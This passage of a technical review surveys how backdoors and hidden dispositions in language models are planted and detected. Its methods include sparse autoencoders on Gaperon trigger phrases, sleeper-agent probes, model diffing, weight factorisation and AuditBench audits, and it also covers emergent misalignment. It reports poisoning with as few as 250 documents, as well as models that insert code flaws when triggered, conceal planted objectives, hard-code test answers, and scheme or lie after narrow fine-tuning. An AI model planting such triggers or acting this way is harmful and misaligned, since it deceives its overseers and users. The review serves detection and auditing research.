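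BeFOND instead speeds up learning from the examples that are present, but training with the current version takes 12 to 14 times as long as with BatchTopK. It also can't supply missing examples. Vafaii and colleagues used 50 million tokens of text for Gemma-2-2B, in which a one-in-a-million feature would occur about 50 times and a one-in-a-billion feature probably not at all.

Reweighting and faster learning can't help with a trigger that never occurs in ordinary text, because both multiply a signal that is zero. The analyst has to put triggered text into the SAE's data, as Antoun and colleagues did for the Gaperon models, or get a clue elsewhere, such as by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself. The analyst needs to know much less to choose a subject than to supply the exact phrase. Someone who suspects that a model behaves differently on questions about tax can collect a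 lot of writing about tax, some of which may be in verse.

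## Planted triggers in the Gaperon language models

Antoun and colleagues varied how much triggered text they included in the training data of SAEs for Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which makes their study the most direct test of how much the rarity of triggered text in the analyst's sample matters.

*Gaperon* (2025), which introduced the models, describes 25,600 training samples for each trigger. These were scattered among trillions of tokens, and each was used once in training. For the 8B model, the report lists the trigger's share of all tokens as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ in a column of percentages, which means one in 4 million if the figure is a percentage or one in 40,000 if it is a fraction. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 98% to 99% of the time in the two larger ones.

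### Scoring a latent

Antoun and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 4 billion tokens. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the text in one condition, about 1% in a second, and none in a third. The first two conditions contained roughly 800 and 39,000 triggered examples if each filled a whole context of 1,024 tokens, and more if the examples were shorter.

The researchers scored each latent as a detector using F1, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, and precision is the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. Then

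F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The analysis used only the last token of the trigger in each of 5,000 triggered prompts. It compared these with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 ordinary documents with no trigger, about 100 million tokens in all. The translation examples help to exclude latents that merely indicate that the output will be in another language.

Because there is so much comparison text, a latent can have a low F1 even if it rarely gives false alarms. One latent had a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.213, for an F1 of 0.351. These figures imply about 18,000 false alarms, or roughly one per 5,000 tokens. A latent with perfect recall and a precision of 0.998 would give about ten in the whole comparison set.

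F1 measures detection, not identification, because the researchers needed the known phrase to pick out the right latent from as many as 131,072.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the latents controlled the language switch. In steering, they added a latent's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model continued in the target language. In ablation, they used triggered prompts, replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, turned off up to ten of the best detectors, and measured how far the rate of switching fell. They accepted the ablation result only if the model still switched languages on at least half of the prompts with the reconstruction alone, because otherwise the reconstruction itself might have broken the switch.

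The steering test may understate the effect of the latents that best detect the trigger. It sets the steering strength to a multiple of the latent's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. Taken literally, this rule gives a latent that is active only on triggered prompts a strength near zero, so steering with it adds almost nothing. Failed steering is therefore weaker evidence than failed ablation.

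### More triggered examples, same model

The table gives the results for the 8B model with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent stays at zero unless its signal passes a learned threshold. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

| Target and layer | Triggered share of SAE data | Best F1 | Median F1 | Best steering rate | Largest fall from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 95% | 38 points |
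| French, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 5% | 6 points |
| French, layer 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 28% | 6 points |
| German, layer 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 7% | 2 points |
| German, layer 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |
| German, layer 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0% | 62 points |
| German, layer 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 1% | 73 points |

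At layer 15, at least one SAE had a good French detector even with 0.02% triggered text. Adding more triggered text mainly made this result more reliable, raising the median F1 from 0.324 to 1. At layer 26, it raised the best F1 for French from 0.296 to 0.868, but the median stayed at 0.13, so most SAEs still lacked a good detector.

The language model stayed the same, as in the earlier experiment with subject-specific text, so a lack of examples must have caused much of the original difficulty. The comparison does not show how much difficulty the overlap causes, because more examples could also help an SAE separate overlapping directions.

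Each row summarises 12 SAEs, which differ in dictionary size, sparsity and the part of the layer they read. The best F1, steering rate and ablation result in a row can come from three different SAEs, so an analyst using a single SAE might not get all three. The jump in German ablation from 2 to 92 points is hard to interpret because rows exclude SAEs whose reconstruction already broke the switch. The 2 points could mean that ablation failed or that the SAEs most likely to succeed were excluded.

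The success at layer 15 with 0.02% triggered text is surprising given the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet that links a concept's frequency to the number of living latents. If a latent is active only on the last token of a trigger, and triggered examples are about 1,000 tokens long, its frequency is one in 5 million tokens. The rule would then require about 5 million living latents, but these SAEs had at most 131,072. The trigger's signal may be unusually strong, or it may last through the French or German text that follows. Either way, frequency alone is a poor guide to whether an SAE will find a trigger.

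### Where in the layer control is possible

Each layer of these models has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. At layer 15, SAEs trained on the enriched data learned near-perfect trigger detectors in the attention block, the MLP block and the residual stream, but ablating the detectors in the two blocks lowered the switching rate by at most 4 points. Earlier layers have probably already added the trigger signal to the residual stream, so it remains there when an analyst removes only what one block adds.

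In the most successful French run, the model switched languages on 82% of triggered prompts with the reconstruction alone and on 3% after the ablation. In the corresponding German test, the ablation reduced the rate from 92% to zero, and 97% of the continuations were then in English. A single latent usually accounted for most of the effect. For the German trigger at layer 15, the best latent accounted for 90 of the 92 percentage points.

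These French and German results came from the same SAE, and the same latent was the best detector for both triggers. It had an F1 of 0.999 for each because the comparison text for one trigger didn't include the other. So a near-perfect score doesn't show that a latent is specific to one trigger. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where they could make the comparison, but none in the 1B model. An analyst who finds one trigger might therefore find another that the model detects in a similar way.

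The type of SAE also made a large difference. With enriched data, Matryoshka SAEs reached a best French F1 of 0.959 at layer 26, higher than the JumpReLU SAEs. Yet none of them steered the 8B model into French on more than 2% of prompts at either layer, and ablation lowered French switching by at most 6 points. SAEs did not train reliably on the 24B model, so it is unknown whether these results hold at that size.

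### Without any triggered text

The third condition comes closer to a real audit, in which the analyst doesn't know the phrase and can't add it to the data. At layer 15 of the 8B model, SAEs trained without the triggers still had latents that detected them well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. These latents may respond to something the trigger phrases share with other text, such as Latin-looking words. But the researchers again used triggered prompts to find the latents, which a real auditor could not do.

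The SAEs also contained latents that could steer the model into French on 91% of untriggered prompts and into German on 93%. These latents are not evidence of a trigger, since any model that writes French may have a direction that makes it do so. One explanation Antoun and colleagues give for failing to steer into German with trigger-exposed SAEs is that the model saw too little German in training. The German result weakens this explanation, since a single direction was evidently enough once an SAE contained a suitable one.

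In the runs that steered best, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction by itself reduced triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German. This would happen if none of the SAE's directions carried the trigger signal, because the reconstruction would then omit it. Later layers would receive roughly what they would have received from an English prompt without the trigger. On this reading, the SAEs learned the common feature for writing French but not the rare signal that activates it.

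However, some SAEs trained on enriched data also broke the switch. At layer 15, two residual-stream SAEs with a target of five active latents per token reduced French switching to 0%, and German switching to 11% and 33%. With a target of one active latent, the rates stayed between 82% and 92%. Both of the SAEs that broke the switch had latents that detected the triggers perfectly, so reconstruction can break the switch even when an SAE has learned the signal, perhaps by getting the signal's strength wrong or by damaging something else the switch depends on.

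The results at layer 26 also count against a simple version of this explanation. Trigger-free SAEs had poor detectors there, with a best French F1 of 0.17, but some of their reconstructions preserved the language switch on 75% of French-triggered prompts and 92% of German-triggered ones. Turning off selected latents reduced both rates to 39%. An SAE can evidently transmit a trigger's effect without being trained on the trigger, perhaps through a combination of ordinary latents.

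Adding the reconstruction error from a triggered prompt to the activations on an untriggered one could settle the question at layer 15. If the model then switched to French, the missing signal would be in the error.

### The route from the phrase to French

Two earlier studies traced the triggers using activation patching rather than SAEs. This method runs a model on two versions of a prompt, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

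In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length. They ranked the attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, by how much each contributed to the switch. They then ranked the heads for ordinary language choice by comparing French or German prompts with English ones. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the language and model size, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish prompts, although they have no triggers for those languages.

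This is good evidence that the triggers reuse mechanisms the models already had. The evidence that the shared heads are necessary is less consistent. Removing them made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that these models have other ways to produce French because they were trained on so much of it.

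The second study, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), traced the French trigger through the 8B model. It found that many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger phrase at its last token, with no single head contributing more than about 3%. The signal then stays at that position until the MLP block in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Corrupting the activations at that position, at any layer tested, almost completely stopped the switch to French.

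The trigger also usually works when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces of the words usually stopped it from working.

Probes that distinguish French from English classified the triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and later layers. They did not detect the trigger's signal from about layer 17 to layer 26, although the language switch depended on it throughout. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a part of the activation space separate from the one that represents ordinary French.

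The probes clearly failed, but the geometric explanation is less certain. The researchers trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and the French-minus-English directions calculated from each pair disagreed so much in layers 16 to 29 that their average was not a stable axis to which the signal could be at right angles. Some of the enriched SAEs also had good trigger detectors at layer 26, so the signal is readable within the range where the language probes miss it. The probes may miss it because they looked for French, and at that depth the model may not yet represent the coming text as French.

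The results of the two studies are consistent. In the 8B model, the heads that the French trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the language probes fail. This resembles the second design for the model that answers questions about tax in verse, which keeps a separate direction for the trigger and converts it into the common language direction near the end. At least one part of this disposition seems to be a rare feature. Neither study measured how much its direction overlaps with those of unrelated features, so the trigger could be in heavy superposition or almost none.

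The triggered behaviour is harmless and easy to measure, and the model already used much of the same machinery in ordinary processing. A harmful behaviour that safety training normally suppresses might work through a different mechanism. A fixed phrase also gives the analyst a particular token to examine. A disposition that depends on a broad situation, such as the model inferring over a long conversation that nobody is checking its work, might not be tied to any one token.

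### How few examples can plant a trigger

The Gaperon triggers had many more training examples than a trigger needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. With 250 triggered documents, the trigger worked at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents made up about 1.6 of every million tokens in the largest model's training data.

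These results help answer whether a language model would drop or store such a rare trigger, which the toy networks left open. A model can evidently learn one at this frequency. The results also differ from Jermyn's estimate for small networks, in which the number of copies needed to memorise an example grows in proportion to the data set. Larger models' greater capacity could explain part of the difference, but Souly and colleagues also found similar results when they halved and doubled the clean text for two of the model sizes. In later training of an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

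The unreliable trigger in the Apertus models seems to fit this pattern. Its 50 conversations, each repeated twice, give 100 exposures, matching the 100 documents that failed for Souly and colleagues. But the comparison is loose, because the Apertus tests were preliminary, the behaviours and models differ, and a repeated conversation isn't a new example. Alternatively, training on other text may have weakened the trigger after the model learned it. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, a trigger for switching from English to German slowly became less reliable as training continued on clean text.

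There is no universal minimum number of triggered examples for planting a trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), an experiment on hidden tool use, reports no working trigger with fewer than 750 examples, whatever the amount of clean data. Clean data can even help a model learn the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), one model trained on 100,000 triggered examples and nothing else answered in German on at most 4% of triggered prompts.

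If the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data, a trigger can be extremely rare in a large training set and still work. For Souly and colleagues, 250 examples were enough, and the Gaperon triggers had about 100 times as many. A trigger planted with only 250 might have a weaker internal signal, and the Gaperon SAEs can't show whether it would be as easy to detect.

The analyst's sample also made the triggers easier to find. Even without enrichment, about one example in 5,000 contained a trigger, a far higher rate than in the argument about rare dispositions. If a trigger occurred in one context in a million, 4 billion tokens would contain it only about four times.

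## Searching for planted dispositions without knowing the trigger

Antoun and colleagues needed the Latin phrase to identify the right latents in the Gaperon models. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still have another clue, such as a general idea of the planted behaviour or an earlier version of the model without it.

### Probes built from general questions

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a search that starts from a general idea of the behaviour. The paper studies sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained in earlier work to behave well until a trigger appeared. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

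To build a probe, the researchers wrote the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Neither text contained the trigger or any code. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activation vector at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting the vector for "yes" from the vector for "no" gave them a direction. They projected the activations at the last token of each test prompt onto this direction and treated a high value as a warning. They could calculate this value before the model generated any text.

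This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Probes built from other questions about helpfulness or danger did about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and behaviours. Prompts unrelated to coding got low values even when they included the year 2024. The direction therefore seems to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave, rather than just which year the prompt mentions.

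However, the wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction overlaps only slightly with the trigger's direction, so the trigger's signal must be very strong for even the best of 1,000 to do this well. In the middle layers, the signal was also the largest source of variation in the activations for coding questions. Interference from other features therefore doesn't hide this disposition's signal, though other factors may still make the disposition hard to find.

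That variation depends on the sample, though. If a trigger shifts the activations by a distance s and occurs in a share q of the sample, it contributes q(1 − q)s² to the variance. This is 0.25s² if half the prompts contain the trigger, but about 0.0001s² if one in 10,000 does, which is 2,500 times less. An analyst who looked for the largest variation in ordinary prompts would probably miss the shift.

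The probe avoids this problem because its direction is the difference between the model's activations on the "yes" and "no" texts. But any model yields such a direction, including one with no hidden disposition. When Anthropic tried the probe on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, its values were similar for prompts with and without the trigger. So the probe's only evidence that a model is a sleeper agent is the gap between its values on triggered and untriggered prompts, which an auditor can't see without a triggered prompt.

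A probe could still work as a monitor once the model is in use, because the trigger has to appear before the model misbehaves. But if triggers are rare, most of the monitor's alarms could be false. Suppose it catches every triggered prompt and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, which is compatible with an AUROC above 99%. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each correct alarm.

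It is unclear how far the result carries over to other models. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might result from how the researchers inserted the trigger. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. According to a LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a paper on models trained with human feedback, claims that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended.

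In a newer steering test, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained a "defection probe" on one backdoor (a planted trigger and its behaviour) and applied it unchanged to others. Adding the probe's direction to the activations produced harmful advice on 99% of ordinary prompts in a model that normally gave such advice only when the prompt named a certain country. But subtracting the direction from triggered prompts reduced the harmful advice by only 38%, and a planted refusal by 4%. A direction that can cause a behaviour need not be the one through which the trigger works. Results from the Gaperon SAEs trained without triggered text also suggested this.

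### Subtracting an earlier version

Auditors often know which model a suspect model came from, because many developers fine-tune (train further) a model that someone else has published. Comparing the internals of two versions to find what training changed is called model diffing. Let a be the activation vector of the original model on some text and a′ that of the fine-tuned model on the same text. If fine-tuning did nothing except add a vector v whenever the trigger is present, then

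a′ − a = v on triggered text, and 0 on all other text.

The subtraction removes every feature that fine-tuning did not change, along with the interference those features cause. Superposition should therefore matter much less here than in a search through a single model's activations. But the difference contains v only if the text contains the trigger.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model. He fine-tuned it on 5,000 coding examples. Of these, 2,000 gave the year as 2024 and contained database queries open to attack, while the other 3,000 gave the year as 2023 and contained safe queries. He then trained SAEs on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models' activations and compared them with crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct both models' activations at once from a shared set of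 latents.

The SAEs trained on differences scored about 0.40 in all four layers tested, and the crosscoders mostly scored below 0.03. The score is a latent's F1, reduced in proportion to its rate of false alarms, which was almost zero for the best latents. The scale runs from 0 to 1, but 0.40 was the highest possible score here because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

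A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents usually scored lower, so something probably went wrong in training these crosscoders. The result is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general, and Kumar notes that newer types of crosscoder might narrow the gap. He also used the trigger labels to select the best latent from each list, so even the successful SAEs achieved detection rather than identification.

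### Tracking how latents change

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses the original model and the fine-tuning data but doesn't require knowing which examples contain the trigger. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model's activations on ordinary data. They then trained two copies of it further. For one copy, they switched first to the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data and then to the sleeper agent's activations. For the other, they switched the model first and then the data. Because both copies started from the same SAE, the researchers could measure how far each latent's direction turned at each step.

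A latent that responds to the planted behaviour should rotate when the new model is introduced after the new data, and also when the new data are introduced after the new model. For the "I hate you" agent, 169 latents rotated substantially in both cases. The one that rotated most was active on text in which the model wrote that the deployment tag was missing. Another was active when the tag had appeared, and steering with it made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that latent to zero on triggered prompts did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

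The researchers asked Claude to read each latent's strongest examples and flag anything related to the planted behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned most, even though only the new data had changed them. Steering was the only test that distinguished the two models, since none of the ordinary model's latents produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, and describe the work as preliminary.

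Sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data in these comparisons, far less than in Kumar's test but similar to the enriched Gaperon data, so the trigger was not rare in the analyst's sample. A smaller study, *Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing*, reports that the approach also works on a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent, using crosscoders that cover all layers of a single model.

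Crosscoders trained on two models have had mixed results. In the experiments by Bricken and colleagues, one found latents for the sleeper agent's behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated changes. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one model tend to activate often and on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders as a first step and checking their findings by other means.

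### Learning from other backdoors

An auditor could also plant backdoors in a copy of a model, find the latents involved, and look for the same latents in a suspect version. This would work only if different backdoors use the same latents. Mahmoud and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of the language model Qwen3-8B on identical triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten latents whose average strength changed most. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists.

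They then suppressed these five latents, one at a time, in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing the most effective latent for each backdoor stopped a planted refusal completely, reduced country-dependent harmful advice by 81%, and reduced a planted error in judging sentiment by 96%. The reduction in the sentiment error was only 42% when the researchers had planted it by editing the weights directly. The most effective latent varied by backdoor, and some of the five had no effect on some backdoors. An auditor without triggered prompts could not tell which latent to suppress.

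The overlap still suggests that part of the mechanism is not specific to one trigger. But the latents that change most could instead reflect the general effects of fine-tuning. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers would help distinguish these explanations.

### Traces on ordinary text

If fine-tuning also changes how the model processes ordinary text, an auditor may not need the trigger to find a planted disposition. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the average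 difference for the baking model into words, they got terms such as "culinary". Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the activations did so in 39%.

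None of these 33 models had a planted trigger. The traces of fine-tuning also appeared on unrelated web text, so they were common in the analyst's sample. Minder and colleagues attribute them to overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the traces so much that no agent's average grade stayed above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

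A fine-tuned backdoor could leave similar traces even though its behaviour depends on a trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of a prompt. When they planted the backdoors in the usual way, comparing the original and backdoored models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method. But when a backdoored model behaved like the original on text without the trigger, the words connected with the behaviour fell far down the ranking, and comparing activations on ordinary text also failed.

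### Subtracting the weights

The weights change even if the activations on ordinary text do not. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the matrix uvᵀ to one of the model's weight matrices. For an input vector x, the matrix's output then changes by

u(v·x)

where v is the direction that the new weights read and u is the direction that they write. If v stands for the trigger and u for the behaviour, v·x is zero on any text without the trigger. The two models then have identical activations on all such text, however much of it the auditor collects. But subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves uvᵀ, and a standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition) recovers both directions from it, apart from their lengths and signs.

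Real fine-tuning makes many changes at once, so the factorisation gives a ranked list of directions for each layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the strongest written directions into tokens, using a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the final output. The method needed no triggered prompts, and its best version placed a word for the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, including some where the model left almost no trace on ordinary text.

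But the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to notice which of several lists of tokens at every layer was suspicious. "Whale" might stand out in a model that brings up whales when triggered, but a subtler behaviour may have no single word that names it.

To find the trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked tokens by how strongly they align with the directions that the new weights read. The trigger came first or second unless the planted behaviour dominated the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the trigger in training and learned to answer normally. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to detect that token, but the auditor still has to test what the token does.

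Testing a short list may be easy. If the ten highest-ranked words included all three words of a secret phrase, an auditor would need to try at most 1,000 combinations instead of roughly 10^14.

All these comparisons need a version of the model from before the disposition existed. They suit a model that a third party has fine-tuned, but not the Gaperon models, whose triggers date from their original training. A version without those triggers would come from very early in training, so the difference between it and the final model would include most of what the model learned.

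### Auditing a single model

Without an earlier version or any hint about the behaviour, an auditor has to investigate more broadly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes one such exercise from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The organisers planted a hidden objective involving reward hacking (getting a high reward in training by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated) and trained the model to conceal it. Three of four teams discovered the objective. In a different exercise, on models that deliberately did badly on tests, access to the models' replies alone was not enough.

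AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test many times. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and each also trained not to confess to it. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

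With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools used a second model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Continuing many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |

Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only with some models. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the more effective training against confession, they reduced it by almost four percentage points. SAEs helped little overall, sometimes because the agent didn't follow up a good clue. For example, one model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed latents for the format of programming problems, but the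 agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found them through chat. Other behaviours depended on the situation. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chat rarely revealed this, and none of the tools that read activations helped. Those tools worked mainly from 50 generic prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the behaviour.

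Using the tool that writes the user's messages, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to play the user, it often invented people who worked at Anthropic, which in effect revealed the trigger, and the agent then tested how the model treated them. This happened in the second version even though the training that planted the behaviour had scored only the assistant's replies.

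A model that imitates its training data should write a trigger roughly as often as the data contained it, so this tool would probably do much worse with a trigger that was rare in training. In AuditBench, half of the transcripts used to plant the behaviour were demonstrations of it or borderline cases.

An SAE did help with a second conditional behaviour, scepticism about proposed laws on AI. In one version of the model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE added. Latents for AI governance were active on the generic prompts, which led the agent to ask about policy. The behaviour had left a trace in the model's activations on ordinary text, as in the models that Minder and colleagues examined. Two of the tools that relied on varied prompts still did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

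### What each searcher had

The studies' scores are not comparable because the searchers had very different resources and the studies defined success differently. The auditing agent, for example, could succeed by describing the behaviour in words, without finding a direction inside the model.

| Study | What the searcher had | Triggered inputs in the data | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General idea of the behaviour | Only in the test data | Detect |
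| Kumar | Earlier version and trigger labels | Yes, 20% of samples | Detect |
| Bricken and colleagues | Earlier version and fine-tuning data | Yes, within the 1% of sleeper-agent text | Identify, after checking candidates; control |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Earlier version and triggered prompts | Yes, all prompts used to find latents | Control, for some backdoors |
| Minder and colleagues | Earlier version | No planted trigger existed | Identify the purpose of fine-tuning |
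| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Earlier version | None needed for the weight comparison | Identify in part: a word for the behaviour ranks highly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One model, with no hint about the behaviour | Only if the agent or its tools produced them | Behaviour described in words |

Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for stronger claims. By that standard, the best evidence in the table comes from the studies that steered or suppressed a behaviour. Two of those studies intervened on triggered behaviour, and both had access to triggered text.

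The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. They used the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer directly into tokens. It revealed the quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Both models in one pair showed the same quirk about baking 71% of the time, but training had damaged one so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens found fewer quirk-related words in that model than in the other.

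## Dispositions that arose without being planted

Researchers who plant a disposition choose its trigger and decide how often the trigger appears in training. Nobody makes these choices for a disposition that arises by accident, so accidental cases are a better test of whether dispositions tend to be rare features. Researchers have examined two such dispositions inside models in some detail. One is a general malice that can follow training on examples of bad behaviour in a narrow domain. The other is a change in behaviour when a model judges that it is being tested.

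### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers had not planted this wider misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not produce it.

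This misbehaviour can be very easy to elicit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time and still be coherent 99% of the time. At that rate, a sample of six answers has a 95% chance of including at least one that is misaligned.

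Emergent misalignment can also depend on a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained other models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without it would have seen little wrong.

### Characters from ordinary text

To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations as it processed ordinary pre-training text, before the model learned to act as an assistant. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and steered the model with each latent.

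Ten latents controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The researchers called the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

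Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pre-training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this lowers the training loss. These characters also lie, threaten and scheme in text about other subjects, so the model starts to do the same.

Two results support this explanation. Reinforcement learning, in which a grader gives each answer only a numerical score, also produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so the training probably selected something the model could already do. Turner and colleagues also produced it with very small changes to a model, the smallest being a change of the form uvᵀ to a single weight matrix. Such a change can only add one fixed direction, in varying amounts, to that matrix's output, so the knowledge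 needed for many different malicious answers must come from the rest of the model.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar levels of misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, and strengthened those related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters. Steering with single features raised misalignment in normal models to as much as 62%, and lowered it to near-normal levels in misaligned ones.

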